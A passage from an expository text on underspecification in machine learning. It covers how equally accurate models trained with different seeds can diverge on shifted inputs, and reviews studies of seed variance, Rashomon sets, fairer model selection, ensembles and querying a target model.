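The genomics example uses real data and a shift that nobody designed to cause trouble. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. D'Amour and colleagues used records from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build scores for the fluid pressure inside the eye, which doctors measure to assess glaucoma risk.

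People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together. A variant that affects eye pressure and a neighbour that has no effect can therefore be almost interchangeable as predictors. Geneticists commonly group correlated variants into clusters and use one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues found 4,054 variants associated with eye pressure, in 129 clusters. They then made 1,000 sets, each with one variant per cluster. A standard software tool picked one set, and the researchers drew the other 999 at random.

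They trained a linear model on each set, using 82,309 people whom they classed as British by genetic similarity, and tested it on 9,662 others from the same group. All 1,000 models had similar errors, though the standard set performed slightly better than the rest. When the researchers tested the models on the 14,898 participants outside the British group, the errors varied far more, and the standard set did no better than the random ones. Adding genetic information generally still improved on predictions from age, sex and body mass index alone, but by widely varying amounts. The patterns in which variants occur together differ between populations, so a variant that is a good proxy for its neighbour in one group may not be in another.

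The rank correlation between a model's error on the British test set and its error on the non-British set was 0.135 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20), where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. A low correlation is unsurprising, because the errors on the British set are so close together that much of their ranking is due to chance. Still, a developer with only British test data would have no other basis for choosing a model. The way the researchers generated the models is a greater limitation. A geneticist who runs the standard tool on the same data gets the same variants every time, so the example shows that equally good models exist, but not that ordinary practice produces a mixture of them.

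### Why more data of the same kind may not help

A larger sample can settle which model is right if it includes inputs on which the candidates differ. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) proved a result for the case where it never includes such inputs. Their learner only observes a system running normally, and must then predict what the system will do after someone intervenes and sets part of it by hand.

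The core of the proof is to consider two models that agree with everything the learner could observe but give different answers for, say, 40 percent of the possible interventions. The learner receives the same data whichever model is true, so it makes the same predictions either way. Its error rates under the two possible truths therefore add up to at least 40 percent, so at least one of them is 20 percent or more. In general, the worst-case error is at least half of the largest disagreement between models that fit the data, however much data of the same kind the learner collects.

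The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not imply that a learner will do badly on the system it faces. A learner can still predict perfectly if its built-in preference, like the preference for a straight line in the opening example, happens to be right.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also trained ordinary image networks on 60,000 images of three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink was correlated with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, and the networks' outputs differed from the labels implied by the digits' shapes on 26 percent of the edited images. A rule based only on colour would differ from those labels equally often, which suggests that the networks had come to rely on colour.

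Testing the true system on well-chosen inputs can distinguish between models that fit passively collected data equally well. Khanzadeh and colleagues keep a list of candidate models, find an intervention on which the candidates disagree, observe the true outcome, and discard every candidate that got it wrong. They repeat this until no permitted intervention separates the remaining models. If the true model was on the original list, the remaining models then agree with it on every permitted intervention. In the digit experiment, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

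The guarantee fails if the list of candidates omits the true model. The researchers tested this with networks that bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, and twenty random checks caught only 69 percent of the resulting false certificates. A developer who can query the model being imitated can use a similar method, which has the same weakness.

### Whether training finds such models

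These arguments show that held-out error cannot rule out models that behave differently on shifted inputs, but not that ordinary training of a large network produces such models, or that the models differ on inputs that matter in practice. A training method may consistently produce one solution, and that solution may be good.

D'Amour and colleagues therefore propose that a developer train the same pipeline many times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the seed. After confirming that the models have nearly the same held-out error, the developer runs stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary held-out data does not check. A stress test may compare accuracy across subgroups, measure accuracy on data from another source, or change a detail of an input that should not affect the output and check whether it does. D'Amour and colleagues ran such experiments in image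 recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of kidney injury from patient records, and reported evidence of underspecification in each.

A wide spread of stress-test scores is not enough evidence that a good fit leaves behaviour on new inputs undetermined. If the models with slightly lower held-out error also do better on the stress test, the models did not fit equally well, and the developer could have chosen well by held-out error alone. D'Amour and colleagues therefore check whether held-out and stress-test scores are correlated.

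A pipeline can be underspecified even if retraining it with different seeds gives a narrow spread of results. Changing the seed produces only some of the models that fit the data, which is why D'Amour and colleagues call their own test conservative. If a training method strongly favours colour over shape, every run will produce a model that classifies by colour, and these models will fail on the same images. This looks like a structural failure, although a model that classified by shape would have fitted the data just as well.

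Seeds also cause test scores to vary when there is no distribution shift. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes this variation when calculating how much evidence researchers need before claiming that one medical-imaging model beats another. Two runs can get different scores because one happened to get a few more of the hard cases right, and that alone would not mean that they had learned different rules. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues also look for systematic differences between models.

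## The view that differences between training runs are mostly noise

According to the noise view, luck explains nearly all of the difference in test scores between runs of the same training procedure, at least on inputs from the training distribution. Jordan (2023) made the strongest case for this view in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, using hundreds of thousands of image classifiers. The paper's first version, *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), had a subtitle describing the variation between runs as "harmless and inevitable", a phrase that is not in the later title.

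### The same training, 60,000 times

Researchers usually compare training methods by their test accuracy, but the random seed can affect it more than the method does. For most of the history of CIFAR-10, the best two methods were less than one percentage point apart, while two seeds of one standard method could differ by 1.3 points. Either some seeds produce better networks, or the test set is too small to rank networks this close together.

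To find out which, Jordan trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Jordan did 60,000 runs at each length, changing only the seed, and recorded every network's predictions on the 10,000 test images. After 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, but some networks exceeded 95%.

Jordan then split the test images into two halves. If some seeds produce better networks, the networks that do well on one half should also do well on the other. After 4 epochs they did, but after 64 epochs the relationship had almost disappeared. The top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. A developer who trained many networks and kept the highest scorer would have gained almost nothing on new images.

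### Independent errors

The same pattern holds for individual images. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. Errors are independent if a run that gets one image wrong is no more or less likely than other runs to get any other image wrong. A test on n images then works like tossing n coins with different biases, and the variance of the test error between runs is

(1/n²) · Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

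Only images that some runs get right and others get wrong add to this sum. The usual shortcut of assuming that every image has the same average error rate therefore overestimates the variance, by a factor of about 2.5 in Jordan's data.

For the 64-epoch networks, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

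Any variance beyond the coin-toss prediction suggests that some runs are better than others overall. A run's true accuracy is its accuracy over an unlimited supply of images from the same distribution as the test set. Jordan proved that subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance, with a tiny correction for the size of the test set, gives an unbiased estimate of how much true accuracy varies between runs.

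| Training length | Gap between best and worst run | Observed standard deviation | Standard deviation if errors were independent | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 epochs | 6.6 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 64 epochs | 1.4 | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.033 |

The short runs differ in true accuracy, perhaps because some are further along than others when training stops, but the full-length runs hardly differ. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and estimated almost the same spread in true accuracy, 0.034 percentage points.

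Two training runs can diverge even when they share a seed. Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and changed nothing else. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, likewise found that tiny changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that the effect fades quickly if the change comes later. Such sensitivity makes it hard to see a seed as a meaningful choice, but it doesn't prove that the resulting networks are equivalent, since a small change can also determine which of two very different solutions training reaches.

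### Why runs disagree about as often as they err

On a yes-or-no task, a set of training runs is calibrated if, for every p, the correct label is "yes" for a fraction p of the inputs that a fraction p of the runs label "yes". For example, of all the photographs that 30% of runs label "cat", 30% really show cats.

Within one group, two randomly chosen runs disagree when one answers "yes" and the other "no":

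disagreement = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

A single run makes a mistake when the right answer is "yes" and it answers "no", or the reverse. The right answer is "yes" for a share p of the inputs, and a share 1 − p of runs answers "no" to them, so

error = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

For p = 0.7, the error rate and the disagreement rate are both 42%. Because the two rates are equal in every group, they are also equal over the whole distribution. Under calibration, the correct answers in a group are distributed like the answers of one more run, so a run differs from the truth as often as it differs from another run.

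In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved the general result, which covers any number of classes and requires calibration only on average across them. When calibration is imperfect, the disagreement rate and the error rate differ by at most their measure of the calibration error. In one experiment, networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and differing only in their starting weights made mistakes on 33.7% of test images and disagreed on 30.7%. With that error rate, disagreement could have been anywhere from zero to about 67%, twice the error rate.

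Jordan used calibration to predict how much test scores should vary. With two classes, an input in a group with share p contributes a variance of p(1 − p), which is half the group's error rate. So if true accuracy barely varies between runs, the variance of the test error is about e/(2n), where e is the average error rate and n is the number of test inputs. With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.22 percentage points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into positive and negative in different ways, and it fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The variation is inevitable in the sense that calibrated runs that make mistakes must get varying scores on a finite test set.

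The argument depends on calibration, which Jiang and colleagues observed in trained networks but did not derive. Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) and found that calibration got worse on inputs where the networks disagreed more, and even worse on shifted inputs. Checking calibration on new data also requires correct labels, and a developer who has those can measure the error directly.

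Kirsch and Gal add that disagreement reflects total uncertainty, which includes what the models have failed to learn as well as any randomness in the right answers. This weakens the case for calling the disagreement noise. Most CIFAR-10 photographs have one clear label, so if only a third of runs recognise a frog, the training data and method have not determined the answer, though more data might. For a single input, that is very close to underspecification. Jordan's results show only that these differences average out over many inputs from the training distribution.

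### Imitating a target that varies

Some targets are themselves random. A doctor who sees the same borderline scan twice may call it suspicious once and harmless once. If the doctor answers "suspicious" with probability p each time, independently, two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If a share p of imitators also answers "suspicious", two imitators differ at the same rate, and so do an imitator and the doctor. With p = 0.7, fidelity on that scan is only 58%, even though the imitators as a group answer "suspicious" exactly as often as the doctor does.

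Imitators are therefore likely to disagree sometimes where the target itself varies, and low fidelity there doesn't prove that a copy is bad. A sensible benchmark for fidelity is how often the target agrees with itself, though an imitator can score higher than that. Two imitators that always answered "suspicious" would each match the doctor 70% of the time and never disagree with each other, but neither would reproduce the doctor's variability.

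This explanation does not apply if the target always gives the same answer to the same input. Calibration can still hold across groups of inputs, and a developer could then estimate the imitation error from how often two imitators disagree, without querying the target again. But the estimate would be too low if the imitators tended to make the same mistakes.

### Equal accuracy without equal answers

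One objection is that people receive individual decisions, not average accuracy. In Jordan's data, 36.2% of the 64-epoch networks classify one test image correctly, and 60.7% classify another correctly. 21.83% get both right, close to the 21.97% expected if the errors were independent. But the seed still matters a lot for a single input, since two randomly chosen networks differ 46% of the time on whether they get the first image right.

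The noise view doesn't resolve this for a person who depends on one model's decision, but that doesn't refute it, because it is a claim about averages. Those averages are also stable only over many inputs. On 100 images with the same mix of easy and hard cases, independent errors would give a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, ten times the figure for 10,000. A clinic with only hundreds of patients would notice differences that disappear in a national average.

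Language models show the same contrast. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. Accuracy was generally consistent within each size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had suddenly spiked. But agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). These small models get many questions wrong, so the calibration argument would also predict plenty of disagreement.

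Disagreement matches error less exactly when runs share a starting point. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned one pretrained language model, RoBERTa-large (trained it further on a specific task), with five seeds per task. On a large task of judging whether film reviews are positive, the runs made mistakes on 4.3% of inputs but disagreed on only 1.9%. On a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, they made mistakes on 8% and disagreed on 4%. Calibrated runs would have disagreed about twice as often, so these runs must have shared most of their mistakes, possibly because they all inherited the same pretrained network. Agreement among fine-tuned copies can therefore make them look more accurate, or more faithful to a target, than they are. On COPA, a small test of causal reasoning, the runs instead disagreed more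 often (32.4% of inputs) than they made mistakes (26.8%).

### Where runs differ in quality

Jordan reports two exceptions to the main finding. One is unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for BERT-large, so a developer who trained BERT-large several times and kept the best run really would get a better model. The other exception is shifted test data. The ImageNet networks that were nearly tied on ordinary photographs varied several times as much on sketches of the same kinds of object, with a standard deviation of 0.257 points.

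Poor settings can have a similar effect, which may barely show in the raw scores. When Jordan used twice the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance of true accuracy rose about fivefold. So the noise view applies to well-tuned training that runs to completion, rather than to neural networks in general.

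Recent work on larger language models gives this view mixed support. *Signal and Noise* (2025) trained ten models with about a billion parameters each. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between seeds also tended to vary more between the last few saved versions of a single run. This pattern would be expected if much of the variation between seeds were the same kind of fluctuation that occurs within a run. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even with the data order fixed, but relatively stable scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage. A wide spread alone does not show whether the models differ in quality or only in which questions they get right.

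*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) tested this view by comparing pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If no seed were better than another, the share of pairs that differ significantly should roughly match the significance level, such as 5% of pairs at the 5% level. HellaSwag had fewer significant differences than expected by chance, which fits the noise view, but the question-answering benchmark nq had more, which does not.

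Jordan's formula also provides a rough check on other studies. If errors are independent, scores cannot vary more between runs than the ordinary sampling variance, which is calculated as if every question had the same chance of a wrong answer. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a fine-tuning project in which training variance was roughly twice the sampling variance. If that estimate is right, the runs differed in quality as well as in which questions they got wrong.

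Such differences can arise when a model either acquires a skill or fails to, because the outcome affects many answers together. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) accept that variation between seeds may be benign when the test inputs resemble the training data, but show how an average can hide a split between runs. In each of 80 runs, they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. With 10% multiple-choice questions, the runs fell into two clusters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. One cluster scored near zero because the models had not learned to answer in the required format. The other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing.

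The training loss showed no such clusters and varied smoothly across the 80 runs. The split also appeared in the loss on the exam questions, so it was not an artefact of marking answers right or wrong. A version of the model three times as large scored at or above the guessing level in every run. The experiment resets part of a trained model instead of training from scratch, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found related behaviour in ordinary training runs of the small models that van der Wal and colleagues released. In those runs, abilities appeared suddenly when a model learned the attention patterns (rules for which earlier words to draw on) that a task requires, and the timing depended on chance.

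Seeds can also affect properties other than accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which software can prove that small changes would leave a network's answer unchanged. Across only ten seeds, this share varied by as much as 83 percentage points. The paper also repeated Jordan's test of whether seeds that do well on one set of test data also do well on another. Jordan found a correlation of about 3% for accuracy, but for certified robustness it was 96.3% on one dataset and 45.5% on another. On the first dataset at least, the networks differed in ways that persisted on new test data and that a comparison of accuracy would not reveal.

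Differences that arise in pretraining can also survive later training. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) took 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds and fine-tuned each resulting model with ten further seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for about 74% of the variance in how well the final models generalised. Repeating only the fine-tuning, as many studies do to save money, would have missed most of that variation. Pretraining loss only weakly predicted which models would generalise well. Across 278 seeds, lower loss was associated with better generalisation (a correlation of −0.41), but only 2 of the 27 models in the lowest-loss tenth (7.4%) were high performers, which is not significantly more than the 5.4% found overall.

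## The view that having many good models is useful

If held-out error cannot distinguish between several models, a developer can choose among them on other grounds with little or no loss of accuracy. Supporters of this view look for models in the Rashomon set that are easier to understand, fairer or more robust. They also treat disagreement between models as a warning that a particular prediction is unreliable.

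### Why a simple model is likely to exist

Rudin argues that when outcomes are noisy, developers can often use a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree, without losing accuracy, although they usually expect to lose some. The argument builds on *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* and has two premises. First, every complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ of it. Second, the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, meaning some model f together with every model within δ of f. The simple model near f is therefore in the Rashomon set, so it is nearly as accurate as the best complex model. If the set contains four such balls that do not overlap, it contains at least four different simple models.

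Prison data from Singh and Castillo fit this argument. They compared scoring rules with whole-number weights against CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. On the training data, CatBoost led by 2.3 percentage points in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on people who reoffended and the accuracy on people who did not. On people released in 2019, the two methods scored 70.7% and 70.0%.

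Either premise can fail. No short decision tree closely approximates a system that translates text, and if the target's outputs have no noise, the Rashomon set may be too small to contain the ball. A simple imitator may then have to be less faithful. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports a rule of thumb for checking in advance whether the Rashomon set is large. If several very different kinds of model perform about equally well after training, it probably is. The rule rests on a correlation, but it can save effort because searching for the best simple model may take a great deal of computation.

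### Listing the good trees

Knowing that a simple model probably exists does not produce one. For decision trees, a developer can list the candidates with PRAXIS, the fast approximation by Heile and colleagues, which scores each tree by

objective = mistakes on the training data + γ · number of leaves,

where a leaf is an end point at which the tree gives its answer. In the main experiments γ was 2% of the number of training examples, so an extra leaf had to prevent mistakes on at least that share of the data to pay for itself. The list was meant to include every tree up to five questions deep whose objective was within 3% of the best.

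PRAXIS first checks whether giving every example the same label would stay within this budget. Then, for each possible first question, it quickly completes a tree. If that tree fits the budget, PRAXIS separately searches the two groups of examples that the question creates. Each group gets whatever budget the other leaves over, so if PRAXIS finds a tree for one group that uses less of the budget than before, it searches the other group again with a larger budget.

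PRAXIS took 0.09 seconds on COMPAS, while two exact methods took 7 and 65 seconds. On a dataset with 472 yes-or-no features, it took 35 seconds, while the only exact method that finished took more than 34 hours. On the 22 datasets where Heile and colleagues could check its results against the full set of good trees, PRAXIS found at least 98% of those trees on average.

A developer can score every tree on the list on a second criterion, such as fairness or agreement with a causal hypothesis. Experts can also reject trees for reasons they would have struggled to specify beforehand. For example, a doctor might reject any tree that uses ink on the skin as a feature. But experts can only reject a bad tree if they recognise it. If two features always coincide in the data and both look medically sensible, the list will contain trees that use either one, and experts will not be able to tell by inspection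 which trees will stay accurate in other settings.

### Choosing the fairer model

Black, Raghavan and Barocas apply the same reasoning to discrimination. If two models are equally accurate and one treats groups more equally, a company cannot use accuracy to justify choosing the other. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that finding the least discriminatory model is hard, but that with some effort a company can almost certainly find one that discriminates less than its current model.

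Singh and Castillo ran such a search. They first fitted a scoring rule in which a worsening risk factor could never lower a person's score. They then used a solver to search for a rule that kept the objective within 1% of the best value and minimised the largest gap in false positive or false negative rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. On the 2019 releases, the largest remaining gap was about 5 percentage points.

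The search achieved less than this suggests, because most of the disparity it was meant to remove was absent from the 2019 releases. The original rules had gaps of 30 points in false positives and 16 in false negatives on the training data, but average gaps of only 2.5 and 5.9 points on those releases.

A fairer model can still make arbitrary decisions about individuals. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a bank will find it harder to justify refusing a loan if an equally accurate model would have approved it. How much this matters depends on the applicant's other options. According to *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Creel and Hellman hold that arbitrariness becomes a serious concern only when one type of system is so widespread that it excludes the same people everywhere. Ganesh and colleagues likewise suggest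 that some arbitrariness may be acceptable in hiring because a rejected applicant, unlike a prisoner seeking parole, can apply elsewhere.

Singh and Castillo therefore looked for a way to settle conflicts between models. They collected 78 scoring rules with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. Two rules picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. They propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the rules produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused.

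Compared with the original rules, this cut false positives on the 2019 releases from 43% to 28%, but raised false negatives from 17% to 31%. Balanced accuracy barely changed. Part of the benefit probably came from correcting a general tendency to predict too much reoffending, since reoffenders made up a much larger share of the training data than of the 2019 releases. The policy's effect also depends on how many models the developer collects. Adding a model can lower a person's score but never raise it, so a large enough pool could rate almost everyone as low risk.

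### Correcting models where they disagree

When two models give very different scores to the same group of cases, they cannot both match the outcomes, so the outcomes can show which model needs correcting. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, turn this into a procedure called pairwise reconciliation. It starts with the two models whose scores differ most on a validation set, which consists of labelled cases outside the training data. It collects the cases on which one model scores higher than the other by more than a set margin, and finds which model has the larger squared error there. It then moves that model's scores on those cases by

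shift = λ · (average outcome − average score) + (1 − λ) · (average consensus − average score).

The consensus is the mean of all the models' original scores, and λ sets how much weight the outcomes get. Suppose the worse model gives the disputed cases an average score of 0.70, while 45% of them turn out positive and the consensus averages 0.50. With λ = 0.5, the shift is −0.225, which lowers the model's average to 0.475. The procedure keeps a shift only if it reduces the squared error by at least a set amount. It applies the same shift to new cases on which the two models disagree in the same direction, then moves on to other pairs.

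Haghighat and colleagues tested reconciliation on four datasets, including COMPAS. For each dataset, they trained several types of model, kept the 25 models with the lowest validation error, and repeated the experiment with ten seeds. They counted two models as disagreeing on a case if their scores differed by more than 0.05. Reconciliation reduced disagreement by 91% to almost 100%. Its accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher than that of averaging the 25 scores.

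The models came to agree without becoming much more accurate. The average gap between a case's score and the outcomes of 30 similar cases shrank by only 1% to 5%. Haghighat and colleagues explain that reconciliation cannot detect a bias that all the models share, because it checks only cases where they disagree. They therefore add local patching, which corrects a model that consistently scores too high or too low compared with the outcomes of similar cases. On its own, patching reduced the gap by 6% to 14% but lowered accuracy on all four datasets.

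That gap is a doubtful measure of success because overconfident scores can make it smaller. If 70% of similar cases are positive, a score of 0.7 gives an average gap of 0.42, while a score of 1 gives 0.30. On one dataset, majority voting shrank the gap by 29% even though it made predictions slightly less accurate.

The third method, outlier correction, finds training labels that the models on average confidently contradict, flips them and retrains. This is reasonable if the labels are mistakes, but the answers of a deterministic target are correct labels by definition, and flipping them would teach an imitator to drop the target's rarest behaviour.

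### Voting and abstaining

Another option is to keep the models unchanged and act only on predictions they share. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* on abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They used four network designs, each pretrained on ordinary photographs. For each combination of design and dataset, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer, 1,000 in all. They trained another 500 to study the effect of network size.

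The 50 networks in a group did not all agree on 1.2% of images at the low end, for one design on blood cells, and 50% at the high end, for another on breast ultrasounds. By the study's main test, only two of the 1,000 networks were significantly less accurate than the best in their group. That test can miss real differences in small samples, and the breast ultrasound set has 156 test images. A second test, which compares two networks image by image, found many more differences. For one design on CT scans, only 12% of the networks were statistically indistinguishable from the best. Picking the best of 50 after seeing the results exaggerates such differences, but some of the "equally valid" networks may really have been less accurate.

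Lockfisch and colleagues then formed ensembles of two, five or ten networks. An ensemble gave a diagnosis only if all its members agreed, and otherwise passed the image to an expert. Suppose an image has two possible labels and a share p of networks gets it right. A random ensemble of k networks is then unanimously right with probability of about pᵏ and unanimously wrong with probability of about (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 0.9, a single network is wrong 10% of the time, while an ensemble of ten is almost never unanimously wrong but gives a diagnosis only 35% of the time. If p is 0.1, the ensemble also gives a diagnosis 35% of the time, but almost all of those diagnoses are wrong. If every network gets the image wrong, the ensemble always gives the wrong diagnosis and never passes the image to the expert.

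Larger ensembles answered fewer cases, but their answers were generally more accurate. On CT scans, 95.9% of one design's predictions stayed the same when a single network was swapped for another, and 97.5% did when an ensemble of ten was swapped for another. On breast ultrasounds, the share for the same design fell from 90.0% with single networks to 87.9% with ensembles. On chest X-rays, all the networks in an ensemble still agreed on some wrong answers, which Lockfisch and colleagues attribute to biases that the networks share.

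Banerjee and colleagues measured how many mistakes such a system misses. They fine-tuned BERT models to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and sent an input to an expert if the average score was close to the cut-off or if small changes to the input moved the scores a lot. The system could refer up to about a third of the inputs. A single model failed to refer about 40% of its mistakes, an ensemble of three about 25%, and an ensemble of 100 about 15%. Adding models beyond about ten made little difference.

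### Choosing a robot policy by stress test

An ensemble has to run all its members on every input. A developer can instead train several models, stress-test them and deploy only the best. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* for robot arms that learned by trial and error in simulation. Policies trained with different seeds solved the same task in different ways. Some learned to turn a peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, which works in simulation but needs precise timing and tends to fail on a real robot.

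Yin and colleagues therefore added random noise to each policy's actions, measured how often it still succeeded, and kept the policy with the highest success rate. The noise resembles the small control errors of real hardware, so a policy that depends on perfect timing should do badly. Each extra candidate takes a lot of computation, since one training run took 8 to 24 hours on four graphics processors, depending on the task.

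Yin and colleagues write that the noise test correlates well with real-world performance, but they report neither the correlation nor the number of seeds, and they do not compare the chosen policies with the rejected ones on a real robot. They used the chosen policies to train students that work from camera images, and those results do show why the choice of test matters, because ordinary success in simulation would have been a poor guide to which student was ready for use. The student for assembling a drawer succeeded in 84% of simulated attempts but only 15% of real ones, while the student for inserting a peg succeeded in 55% of simulated attempts and 85% of real ones.

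A noise test also detects only the kind of error it simulates, so it would not reveal a policy that fails under unfamiliar lighting. Choosing among equally accurate models cannot prevent a structural failure, because they all share it.

### Asking the target

Imitation offers a further option that ordinary prediction rarely does. Singh and Castillo's labels required five years of observation after each release, and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A target that is still available can answer straight away, on any input the developer chooses. The developer can therefore find inputs on which imitators conflict and ask the target to settle them. Machine-learning researchers call this query by committee. It works as follows:

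1. Train several imitators on the same records, varying the seed and, if possible, the sample of records.
2. Run them all on a large pool of inputs that resembles what the imitator will meet in use.
3. Send the target the inputs on which the imitators are most evenly split.
4. Add the target's answers to the training data, retrain the imitators, and repeat with fresh inputs until conflicts become rare or the budget runs out.

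If the target always gives the same answer to the same input, at least one imitator is wrong whenever they disagree. Suppose two imitators choose between two outputs, each is wrong on 1% of a million inputs, and half of each one's mistakes are shared. They disagree on 1% + 1% − 2 × 0.5% = 1% of the inputs, or 10,000. Querying the target on these inputs would reveal a mistake every time, whereas 10,000 random queries would reveal mistakes on only about 150 inputs.

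At a minute per answer, a human expert would need about 170 hours to answer those 10,000 queries and nearly 17,000 hours to label the whole pool. The developer must also retrain every imitator and run it on the pool in each round. Collecting answers will probably take the most resources when the target is a person, and training will when it is a fast program. Fine-tuning all the imitators from one pretrained model would take less compute, but they would probably share more mistakes, as Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned copies seem to have done. If the target's own answers vary, the developer should also ask some questions twice, since that variation may be why the imitators disagree on an input.

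Even if retraining corrected every mistake that the queries revealed, both imitators would still be wrong on the 5,000 inputs where they made the same mistake. They would then agree on the entire pool, and the procedure would stop. To find shared mistakes, the developer must also query a random sample of the inputs on which the imitators agree. If their answers match the target's on all of 300 such inputs, the developer can be 95% confident that both are wrong on less than about 1% of the inputs where they agree. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 queries, and both limits hold only for inputs like those in the pool.

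## Whether equally accurate models differ on shifted inputs

A developer could compare the noise view and the underspecification view by training the same model many times, changing only the seed, and testing each run on inputs unlike the training data. If the noise view is right and differences between runs are mostly luck there too, the scores should stay nearly as close together as they do on ordinary test data. They may spread widely if, as the underspecification view holds, a good fit leaves behaviour on new inputs open. The result also matters for the third view, because choosing a model by stress test, as Yin and colleagues did with robot policies, gains nothing if every candidate scores the same.

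### How to read a retraining experiment

D'Amour and colleagues check how widely stress-test scores vary among models with nearly equal held-out error, whether held-out error predicts those scores, and whether the differences are systematic. Small experiments can give misleading answers to all three questions.

A stress test has a limited number of inputs, so scores vary between models even when none is better than another. On 1,000 inputs that the models get right half the time, independent errors can produce a standard deviation of up to 1.6 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 2 points, subtracting the variance due to chance (2² − 1.6² ≈ 1.4) leaves a standard deviation of about 1.2 points from true differences between the models. On 100 such inputs, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of 5 points.

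It takes many runs to tell whether held-out error predicts the stress-test scores. A correlation must exceed about 0.63 with ten runs, or about 0.28 with 50, to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

A developer can check whether differences between runs are systematic by splitting the stress test in two, as Jordan did with the CIFAR-10 images, or by using a second, related test. A run that is really worse should do badly on both halves or both tests.

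D'Amour and colleagues compared copies of BERT in their language experiments. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) describe those copies as differing substantially on several stress tests. Another study shows in detail what such copies get wrong on one of these tests, HANS.

### One hundred copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and the runs differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples.

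The training data came from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from several genres of text. On 9,815 pairs that McCoy and colleagues had kept out of training, the 100 copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs. All 100 labeled 6,526 pairs correctly and 526 incorrectly.

The results so far are consistent with the noise view. Two copies can differ in whether they are right only when they give different labels, which happened on 6.9% of pairs. If their errors were otherwise independent, the standard deviation of the scores would be at most about 0.19 percentage points, and the best and worst of 100 runs would typically be about 0.9 points apart. The observed gap was 1.2 points, so chance could account for most of it.

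The copies also shared most of their mistakes. Each was wrong on about 16% of pairs, and two copies differed on only 6.9%, so both must have been wrong on at least 12.5%. From these figures, a developer could reasonably treat the copies as interchangeable.

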